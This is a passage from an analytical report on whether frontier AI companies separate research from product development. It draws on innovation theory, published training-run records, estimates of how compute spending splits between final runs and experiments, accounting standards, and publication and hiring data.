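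In all these models, knowledge moves from research into products. In 1986 Kline and Rosenberg described a process with many more feedback loops. In their account, innovation usually starts with a design for something people might buy. Designers first use existing knowledge and turn to research when that fails. Problems in testing, manufacture or use send people back to the design and sometimes raise questions that science has not answered.

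The transistor is a good example. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, recalls that Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the existing theory of semiconductors was wrong or incomplete, and worked on a better one. Whole sciences have grown out of practical technology in this way. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that metallurgy arose because steel had become important, and that solid-state physics became an important field after the transistor.

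If Kline and Rosenberg are right, a research group that is cut off from products will miss some of the best questions. OpenAI added tests after its staff had trouble with a model they were using internally. A separate research group could have written those tests, but only if someone had told it about the failures and given it access to the model.

Nelson says that in 1959 he still half believed that basic researchers took little interest in practical uses, and that studying the transistor changed his mind. The political scientist Donald Stokes later proposed classifying research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a practical use. Research that does both falls in what he called Pasteur's quadrant, after Louis Pasteur, who studied microbes both to understand them and to prevent disease. Nelson puts computer science there. In two surveys, the academic fields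 that industrial R&D executives found most useful were mostly in this quadrant.

Work in Pasteur's quadrant may not count as basic research under the OECD's definition, however deep it goes. So an AI company could do almost no basic research in the official sense and still learn fundamental things about how models work. It would probably neglect research with no visible connection to its models. *RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Stokes's scheme for keeping the terms "basic" and "applied" and for still treating science and technology as separate.

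Bringing research close to the product has a long-term drawback. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration (trying new possibilities) from exploitation (improving and using what already works). Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from results tend to do more and more of it, which works at first but can ruin them eventually. An organisation that only explores also does badly, because it keeps experimenting without getting much use out of the results.

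March also modelled an organisation whose members learn its shared beliefs while the organisation learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate. If newcomers adopt the shared beliefs too quickly, the organisation loses the chance to learn from them. The model suggests a reason to protect some researchers from the company's current thinking, but it doesn't establish that they need a separate building or how many of them there should be.

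### Predictions and magnitudes

Some of these ideas make testable predictions. If Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein are right, companies should direct research more closely as their products become more valuable, and any remaining freedom should be in the cheaper experiments. A given research idea should also lead to more varied later work in a university than in a company. In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its main line of business, but they admit that this is not a sharp test. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, looks for evidence in mouse genetics, where the model predicts that private researchers will concentrate on projects close to a patent.

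The two-task model predicts that teams with large rewards for releases will do less hard-to-measure work than similar teams on fixed pay. Kline and Rosenberg's account implies that many research questions will come from large training runs and products in use. If instead nearly all useful findings come from small experimental runs, a company would lose less by keeping its researchers separate from development.

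The theories don't show how large any of these effects are. Nobody observes *p* or *z* directly, and in the four-stage example, halving *z* moves the switch to direction as far as doubling the product's value does. An outsider who saw a company start to direct its early research could not tell which had changed. High pay is also poor evidence, because AI companies may pay researchers more to compensate them for lost freedom or to keep them from joining a competitor.

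## What training records show

The theories don't settle how much a company learns from large training runs and how much from small ones. Technical reports, engineers' logbooks and interviews partly answer this by recording what developers knew before a large run, what they changed during it and what they did with the model afterwards.

The most detailed training records come from research institutes, not from the companies that sell the most capable models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* noted that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size, architecture, training data or training methods when it released the model in February 2025. By contrast, in November 2026 the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published six models with *K2-Horizon*, along with their training data, 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs.

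An institute doesn't depend on selling its models, so its records are better evidence of what happens in a large training run than of why a company starts one. Developers also seldom describe runs they abandoned, so the published records probably make large runs look more orderly than they are.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

During pretraining, the training program repeatedly measures the model's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls as developers use more computing. If they scale up the recipe well, it falls so regularly that a simple formula describes it:

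L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computing. The loss never falls below *c*, however much computing the developers use. The gap between the loss and *c* equals *a* when *C* is 1, and *b* determines how quickly the gap shrinks as *C* grows.

Suppose a company does three small training runs, each with 100 times as much computing as the one before. The table gives invented losses for these runs and the formula's forecasts for two larger ones.

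| Computing (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Gap above *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 (forecast) | 0.25 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.63 (forecast) | 0.13 |

The first hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 1.0, and the second lowers it by 0.5. If every later increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, all of them together can lower it by only another 0.5, so *c* is 1.5. The smallest run's loss is 2.0 above *c*, so *a* is 2. The gap between the loss and *c* halves with each hundredfold increase, so *b* is about 0.15, because 100^(−0.15) is about one half. For a run with 10,000 times the computing of the largest small run, the formula gives 2 × 100,000,000^(−0.15) + 1.5, or about 1.63.

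An exponent of 0.15 is realistic. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws, gives 0.154 for one formula of this kind. Nearly all the surveyed studies that omit *c* get about 0.05. In the example, a formula without *c* that passes through the two largest small runs also has an exponent of about 0.05, and it forecasts a loss of 1.28, which is lower than the recipe could ever achieve.

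A one percent error in a small run can also change the forecast as much as cutting the large run's computing by nine-tenths. If the largest of the small runs had a loss of 2.02 instead of 2.00, the forecast for the large run would rise from 1.63 to 1.68, which is the loss the original curve predicts for a run with a tenth of the computing.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known demonstration of predicting a large model's loss from smaller models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal company code, which was not in the training data, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, so the run also tested the forecasting method. But OpenAI withheld the model's size and the amount of computing, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

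Newer reports from institutes disclose much more, and the developers try to forecast more than loss. The K2-Horizon team chose its mixture of training data by predicting how full-size models trained on different mixtures would score on benchmarks. Small models are hard to use for these predictions because they often do no better than chance on mathematics and programming problems. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Olmo 3* by measuring how well small models predicted the text of the answers, which improves gradually even while the models still fail the problems.

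Some developers trust these forecasts less. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of 801-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and argues that a series of small runs is useful only if nothing but the scale changes between them. When a question involves the architecture, data and software together, a test big enough to settle it takes as many resources as the full run it was meant to make less risky. The team made two pilot runs, stopped both early, and used them to find faults rather than to extrapolate their scores.

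Even when a company can forecast a model's loss fairly well, it still has to train the model to find out what it can do, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4.5's loss, but its engineers said the model had subtle abilities that nobody had expected. The 801-30B team also found that base models' scores do not reliably predict which will be best after post-training.

### What happens during the run

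Developers don't agree on what to call a final training run. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said of the company's foundation models that "they're all experiments" (interview in Kantrowitz, 2025, *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) calls its model's final run a "production run".

Meta's OPT-175B should have been about as close to a production job as a large training run could get in 2021, because Meta wanted to roughly match GPT-3, which OpenAI had already built, and mostly copied its settings (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). The run still needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. Meta's engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the training job was running only 52 to 59 percent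 of the time.

The learning process also went wrong at times, when the loss climbed and did not come back down. The engineers then returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which determines how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. They tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they went back to the old one. A newer version of their training software helped. Meta released the engineers' 114-page logbook, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted to let other researchers build on the work.

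Hardware failures have remained routine. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 failures in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Replacing a broken chip adds little to knowledge about AI, and Eurostat's rule would exclude it from R&D because it keeps a production system running. Finding out why the loss diverged more plausibly counts as R&D, at least if the answer is new. OPT's engineers often found something that worked without finding out why.

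OpenAI spent far longer preparing for GPT-4.5. In a recorded conversation in 2025, its engineers said they had started work a year before the training run and made several very large runs beforehand to reduce the risk. The job didn't fit into one cluster of chips, so the company had to spread the training over several. It still started the run with many unresolved problems, which the engineers said it almost always does. In *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the conversation, one engineer recalls that the estimated time to completion began at about two years and shrank as the team fixed things.

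One bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made set of notes on the same conversation, quotes the engineers' account of the search. They had several symptoms that looked unrelated, and they voted on the likely cause. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was a fault in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the widely used software library they were building on. The fault affected a code path that most users never take, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

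This work was hard and uncertain, but it was debugging. The number of people OpenAI would need to repeat a training run is a clearer sign of what it learned about training models. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to quotations in Deciphr AI's notes. (Windows Central connects that remark with GPT-4 instead.) Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reported that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. If he was right, the staff had learned things they could use on a different model, although they may have learned many of them in the preparatory runs.

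Training was more orderly for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to one with 32 billion. The larger model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on up to 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this includes time lost to crashes but no substantial changes or new research ideas, which could have made it much longer. The team did shorten the main part of pretraining, stopping at 5.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) instead of the planned 5.93 trillion.

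Developers can learn something for the next run even from one like this. While training K2-V2, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the K2 Team lowered the learning rate towards zero, which was supposed to help. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that below a certain rate one measure of the parameters stopped changing, perhaps because the steps had become too small for the numerical precision of the computation. The team ended pretraining at a higher rate. For all K2-Horizon models except the smallest, it kept the rate constant throughout pretraining and averaged the last few checkpoints instead.

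The team also changed the data mixture partway through pretraining its largest K2-Horizon model. Some of the restarts and sudden jumps in loss occurred on branches of the run that the team later abandoned, so they did not affect the released model. A final training run can therefore include failed attempts that nobody would find by examining the released model.

These runs have a serious weakness as experiments. Most projects can afford only one full-length run, so they have nothing to compare it with. After one trillion tokens, 801-30B's first pilot averaged 47.8 on a set of 22 benchmarks, the second pilot 52.0 and the main run 56.8. The team had changed both the data and the recipe between runs, and it says the improvement reflects all the changes together. The changes produced a better model, but the results are much less useful for working out which change worked.

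Researchers can learn more from a single training run if they plan experiments into it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put many separate experiments into the pretraining of one small model, which was otherwise trained on the same data as an existing model. The loss had no significant spikes, and the experiments did not seem to disturb the run. But the run took 15 days on eight chips, and a company might be more reluctant to add experiments to one that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

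On this evidence, the final pretraining run is mainly a production job, with some experiments. Developers settle most of the recipe beforehand and spend much of the run keeping it going. But they change the recipe when something goes wrong, and some of what they learn is new.

### Post-training changes all the time

Developers get few chances to test ideas in full-size pretraining. The research group Epoch AI found that the time frontier models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods.

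In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that improvements to pretraining have to fit into a few large runs a year, while improvements to post-training can be largely continuous. He reports that the team behind Tülu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute, evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental runs. The project started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and lasted from July to November 2024.

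At least 80 percent of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters. About 19 percent used the one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. Lambert found that results carried over very well from small models to large ones. This supports the idea that most useful findings come from small runs, but counting runs overstates the role of small ones. An experiment on the smallest model took 8 or 32 chips for less than a day, while one on the middle model took 32 or 64 chips for two or three days, so the middle model's experiments probably used more computing in total than the smallest model's.

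The Olmo 3 team also had to repeat its post-training, because there is less theory to predict which settings will work. In one stage it trained four versions at once, each with a different learning rate, then evaluated them, merged some and confirmed which checkpoint to continue from. Reinforcement learning took about five more days, including at least one lost to technical problems. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

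In post-training, experimental runs are hard to separate from the final training run. When a team trains four versions and keeps the best, each version tests a setting and might also go into the product. The team can't know which one will until afterwards. Research and production therefore overlap far more than they do in pretraining.

Developers can change the training tasks and the program that grades them while a model is being trained. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents manage reinforcement learning. In one run, the system made six changes without restarting. Four repaired the grading program, which had, for example, been matching multiple-choice options incorrectly. In another run, the system cut the pool of programming tasks from more than 700 to 271 as training went on.

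The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest K2-Horizon model, for searching, office work, using tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them in a few minutes. In the team's tests, the merged model performed poorly with unfamiliar formats for agent software, among other problems, so the team trained it further to fix them.

### When the result is also for sale

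GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of one model being both a research result and a product. Chen called it OpenAI's "latest scaling experiment" and said that it had performed as the company projected and proved that making models larger still worked. OpenAI began selling access to it the same day, charging developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes this paid release as a "research preview".

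The K2 Team likewise designed its released models to help answer research questions. It trained a conventional model with 32 billion parameters and a model with 36 billion that uses only a small fraction of them for each token, giving both the same data in the same order. The second almost matched the first with about one-seventh as many active parameters. The team also used four of the models to test a published hypothesis about scaling. It adjusted their settings together according to model size, and their loss curves were nearly identical once put on a common scale. The models are available for anyone to download and use, and they are also the data from the experiment.

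Customers can also contribute to the next experiment. For the 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI had human reviewers compare answers from GPT-4 and an earlier model to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's service for software developers. This is evidence that use of one product helped to evaluate the next, but not that the prompts were used in training. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that developers do use customers' feedback to update their models. But developers rarely publish which user data went into which training run, so it is hard to tell how much the customers of one model contributed to the next.

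### Runs that nobody sells

Research and development were nearly merged in GPT-4.5's final training run, but most of the runs in these accounts produced models that nobody intended to sell. They include OpenAI's preparatory runs for GPT-4.5, the two pilots for 801-30B, most of the hundreds of Tülu 3 experiments and the small models on which the Olmo 3 team tested its data. These runs are a separate activity from final runs, because developers can discard the models once they have the measurements. Companies may also spend more on them than on final runs, but confirming that would require their financial records.

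This is still mostly research for the next product. Lambert, who also draws on private conversations with leaders at frontier AI companies, says that language-modelling teams work on the next model or perhaps the next two. He recommends keeping long-term research out of these teams because otherwise nobody will be able to prioritise it. Kelly had a similar worry at Bell Labs. Later in the process, Chen said, the work of making a model cheap to run is "fairly decoupled" from developing what it can do. So even people who describe the training run as an experiment see a division of labour before and after it.

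A company can also publish a very capable model's work while keeping the model to itself. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, Retraction Watch reported that month. Customers could read the proofs, but OpenAI had not so far sold access to the model as a product.

OpenAI may not have trained the model purely for research, even though it didn't release it. An unreleased model may be an early version of a product, or it may be too expensive or risky to sell, and the company may apply what it learned to a model it does sell. An outsider can't tell whether the run was experimental without knowing what OpenAI planned to do with the model when training began. OpenAI had such plans for the models in its August 2026 pause, but companies seldom publish them.

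## What spending and accounts show

Spending data support the same conclusion as the training records. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of three companies. R&D compute is all the computing used to make models, as opposed to serving them to users.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI is at the frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their computing bills in the process. The table's dollar figures for final training runs are calculated from the estimated shares.

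| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3 |

A company pays for most of a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models that came out about a quarter later. They counted each base model once, even if the company released several versions of it.

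### Turning computation into dollars

Companies seldom say what a training run cost. For most models, Denain and Wu start from an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the run took and convert it:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Multiplying the two together, and then by 3,600, gives the operations each chip does in an hour.

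Suppose a run takes 3×10^24 operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at 9.89×10^14 operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation, each chip does about 8.9×10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $6.7 million.

Nobody outside the company knows the utilisation or the price exactly. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The same run would cost $3.6 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and nearly $17 million at 15 percent and $3. To see how far the total could vary, they drew 50,000 random combinations. Each draw used the same utilisation and price for every model, so if the assumptions are too optimistic, they are too optimistic for all the models and the errors don't cancel out.

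Reinforcement learning is harder to price because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. The article gives two ranges for chip utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The same amount of reinforcement learning would cost two to five times as much under the appendix's range.

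The example above is roughly the size of a real run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million H800 hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. People often quoted this as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. If the final run took the same share of spending as at the other three companies, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on computing for the whole effort. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may not work the way those companies do.

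### How far to trust the shares

Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024. The documents, which included projections for the rest of the year, put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. Without that adjustment, final training runs would account for 12 percent of the total instead of 9.6 percent. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, final training runs would account for 8 percent.

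The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, 70,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $400 million. Even with the number of chips, the length of the run and the price all at the top of their ranges, the run would cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

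OpenAI evidently has some way to distinguish training from research, but outsiders don't know what it is. Its training figure alone is about six times the estimate for its final runs, so "training" probably includes many runs that never became products.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because MiniMax's total spending still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million and the other models cost what Denain and Wu think most likely, final training runs would account for just under half of the spending.

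Denain and Wu may also have accidentally used MiniMax's 2024 spending for a period ending in September 2025. MiniMax reported in its draft prospectus that its 2024 spending on cloud services for training was 460.8 percent of revenue, and Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives that year's revenue as $30.5 million. That comes to about $141 million, the same figure Denain and Wu use for the later period. If MiniMax spent more in that period, the share for final training runs should be lower than 22.6 percent.

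Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of the servers it owns. Including those would also lower the share.

All these figures measure spending, which probably understates the share of computation that goes into final runs, because experiments leave chips idle while people debug, wait for the next run or restart a failed job. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs, the final runs that took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending would account for about 17.5 percent of the computation. That would still be a small minority, so the finding that most R&D compute goes to other work looks fairly safe.

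### What the rest of the money bought

The 90 percent of R&D compute that OpenAI used for other things includes synthetic data (training material that models generate), models it never released and experiments at every scale, as well as any basic research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the proportions, so the figure doesn't show that the company does mostly research. Synthetic data can go straight into the next product, and most of the experiments in published training records were also meant to improve the next model. Many experimental runs are like Bell Labs' preproduction models, which were part of development even though they weren't the finished product.

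However, even a very small share of such a budget could pay for a lot of basic research. One percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was $50 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its final training runs.

A product decision can also change the share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because competition left it no time for a bigger one. Meanwhile, its spending on R&D compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run's smaller share of that budget may reflect a rush to release a product rather than a turn towards research.

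If experiments mainly produced discoveries that others could copy, companies behind the frontier should need far fewer of them. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would also reduce MiniMax's need for experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded.

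Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying saves less than one might expect. A company that knows a method exists still has to work out how to use it, and testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of computing. So a good part of the experimental budget probably goes to getting methods to work in the company's own system. Some of this work would fail the OECD's novelty test and so would not count as R&D. Denain and Wu don't think the differences between companies prove much either way, because there are only three companies and the margins of error for each are wide.

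### Where accountants draw the line

Bell's managers could tell roughly what research cost because Western Electric paid for most of the development. An AI company that pays for both itself has to separate them in its own accounts, where the main choice is whether to record a cost as an expense or an asset. An expense reduces profit immediately. Recording the cost as an asset, which accountants call capitalising it, spreads the reduction over the years the asset is useful.

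American accounting rules generally require companies to expense R&D as they incur it, but software has its own rules. If a company is writing software to sell, it starts capitalising the cost once it has established that the product is technologically feasible, and stops when the product is ready for customers. If the company will run the software itself, as most online services do, it expenses the preliminary work and capitalises much of the programming and testing that follows.

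In 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes these rules, dropped the fixed stages for software that companies run themselves. Under the new rules, a company starts capitalising development costs when managers have committed the money and will probably finish the project. Completion doesn't count as probable while the software has novel or unproven features that the company hasn't yet got working. The change becomes compulsory for financial years starting after mid-December 2027.

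The board wrote its software rules mainly for code, and applying them to a model's parameters takes some judgement. But the new test, much like the OECD's definition of R&D, depends on how uncertain the result is. A company that can accurately forecast the result of a training run therefore has a better argument for treating the model as an asset.

The international standard, IAS 38, comes closer to the question of whether research and development have merged, because it makes companies separate the two. Research is original investigation to gain new scientific or technical knowledge, and companies must expense it. Development applies knowledge to a plan or design for something new or substantially improved, before commercial production or use begins. Companies must capitalise it once they can show that:

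- finishing the product is technically feasible
- they intend to finish it and to use or sell it
- they are able to use or sell it
- it will probably bring in money
- they have the resources to complete it
- they can measure its cost reliably.

If a company can't tell the research phase of a project from the development phase, it must treat all the spending as research. A company in which the two had merged completely would therefore have to expense everything as research, even if all of it went into a single product.

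MiniMax follows international accounting rules and expenses the costs of "model training, fine-tuning and experimentation" as R&D, so the final training run of a model it sells comes under the same heading as an experiment it discarded. This doesn't show that MiniMax can't tell the two apart. It may have judged that its models didn't meet the conditions for capitalising their costs, for instance because it wasn't sure they would make money.

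MiniMax records the cost of running models for customers as cost of sales. The percentages in its prospectus imply that in 2024 it spent between five and six times as much on cloud services for training as on running its models. Its accounts do separate production from R&D, but they count making the model as R&D and only running it for customers as production.

Even separating training from serving customers takes some work. MiniMax moves computing resources around as needed and uses one software framework for both training and running models, so it has to keep track of what the chips were doing. A model does the same kind of computation when it generates answers for reinforcement learning, which is part of training, as when it answers a customer, which is a sale.

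MiniMax reported that training costs had fallen from more than 1,300 percent of revenue in 2023 to 266.5 percent in the first nine months of 2025. It attributed this partly to its move from "research-intensive development to scaled commercial deployment". But the percentage would have fallen as sales grew even if MiniMax had done the same amount of research.

### American filings

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in the United States on 26 October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, an investment research site, puts the figure for the third quarter alone at $9.863 billion and notes that it covers more than serving customers. Unlike MiniMax's headings, which group costs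 by purpose, "compute and infrastructure" groups them by what the company bought, so nobody can calculate from it alone what Anthropic spent on R&D compute, let alone on final training runs.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 costs at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running its models. It treated the whole $4.1 billion as R&D compute. That total doesn't separate spending on the models Anthropic released from spending on the experiments behind them.

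Other American figures have the same problem or a worse one. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines the two companies' results, including those from before the purchase, so a company-wide R&D total would mix spending on rockets with spending on language models. The industry codes on the filings don't help either. Anthropic's is for packaged software, and SpaceX, though best known for launching rockets, has a neighbouring code for computer programming and data processing.

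OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The payments to Microsoft don't show whether the chips were used to run experiments, train products or answer customers.

Managers also have reasons to prefer one treatment to another, because capitalising a training run raises this year's reported profit and lowers later years'. The effect can be large. If Epoch AI guessed right about the two years, the documents OpenAI showed investors in 2024 listed $2 billion of research compute as $1 billion, which would make the lower figure a poor measure of its research. OpenAI also did the reverse of what IAS 38 requires, since it spread out the cost of research and apparently not the cost of training. It may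 have had good reasons, and figures for investors don't have to follow the rules for published accounts.

None of these accounts show the purpose of individual experiments. Suppose two researchers train identical small models, one to learn why models memorise text and the other to stop the next release from repeating customers' data. Only the first researcher might be doing basic research, but MiniMax would record the same R&D expense for both runs.

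## What papers, jobs and closed research groups show about basic research

A researcher studying why models memorise text would probably want to publish the answer, while one fixing the next release might not. A company's papers, hiring and closures of research groups may therefore show something about its basic research that its accounts don't.

A company can do less basic research, publish less of it, or study a narrower range of questions. People often mistake evidence of one of these changes for evidence of another. Suppose a company finishes 100 basic research projects a year and publishes 80 of them, then becomes more secretive and publishes only 40. Its output of papers halves, but it does as much research as before. It could also keep publishing 80 papers a year after moving everyone who studied vision or robotics to language models.

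### Counts of papers

The share of industry-funded papers at ten leading AI conferences rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). The study examined 49,811 papers from 1998 to 2022 and counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements thanked a company for funding.

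The number of industry-funded papers may still have grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of about 26 percent a year. If Gnewuch and Ruas's ten conferences also grew at that rate from 2020 to 2022, the number of industry-funded papers rose by about 30 percent while their share fell.

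The data also have gaps on frontier AI companies. The database didn't cover NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and a company's own researchers may not thank their employer for funding. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that OpenAI mostly publishes through its own channels, and they suspect that other large companies are moving toward doing the same. Their figures stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, before companies were competing to sell chatbots.

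Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined what happened to 9,253 papers after they were posted online. All had accompanying code, and they came from computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Of the papers by university and other public researchers, 23.2 percent went on to full publication, compared with 14.3 percent of those by mixed teams and 4.7 percent of those by company researchers alone.

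Only about 5 percent of the sample came from company teams, so the 4.7 percent represents roughly 22 papers. The gap is still too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure secrecy, because all these papers were already public. Company researchers mostly don't need formal publications for their careers the way university researchers do. Houssard also studied industry as a whole rather than frontier AI companies, and compared groups of authors rather than years, so the result can't show that companies have become less open.

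Houssard has better evidence about the range of questions. The study measures variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is topic *i*'s share of all the topics a group's papers cover. Entropy is highest when a group spreads its papers evenly across topics. With logarithms to base 2, four equally common topics give an entropy of 2. If one topic makes up 85 percent and the other three make up 5 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.85.

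In all four fields, company papers had lower entropy than academic ones, even in samples of equal size. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. Mixed teams chose topics much as company teams did, and Houssard concludes that company authors pull their academic partners towards industry's interests. But academics who already work on those topics may be more likely to find company partners.

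Companies also disclose less about the models they sell. In May 2024, several of them revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their flagship models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they make public. The average score then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies. Outsiders who want to do basic research on these products need facts such as how much computing was used to train them.

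### Job advertisements and departures

Piskala (2026) argues in *The AI Roles Continuum* that the boundary between research and engineering has collapsed, based on job advertisements and careers pages. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title and has written that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". OpenAI has advertised for research engineers who can both improve huge computing systems and build "the science behind the algorithms".

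Piskala argues from examples rather than a survey. The paper doesn't state how many job advertisements it draws on or how they were chosen, and it labels its hiring chart "illustrative". The Anthropic page dates from 2023, the DeepMind advertisement was for a job in sustainability, and some of the evidence about Meta comes from one applicant's blog. Piskala admits that advertisements can be aspirational and limits the claims to 2024 and 2025.

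Even if Piskala is right that research and engineering overlap, research and product work may still be separate. An engineer who keeps hundreds of experimental runs going may never work on anything the company sells. Piskala puts frontier AI companies at the research end of the range and companies that build products on other people's models at the engineering end. Microsoft still has a separate division, Microsoft Research, where jobs often require a doctorate and a record of publications.

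Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous year, 60 percent of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

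Current and former staff gave Nolan reasons for the departures other than the company's turn to products, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they are listed. Most of those leaving were also joining companies that sell models, so the departures don't clearly show that scientists were trying to get away from a company focused on products.

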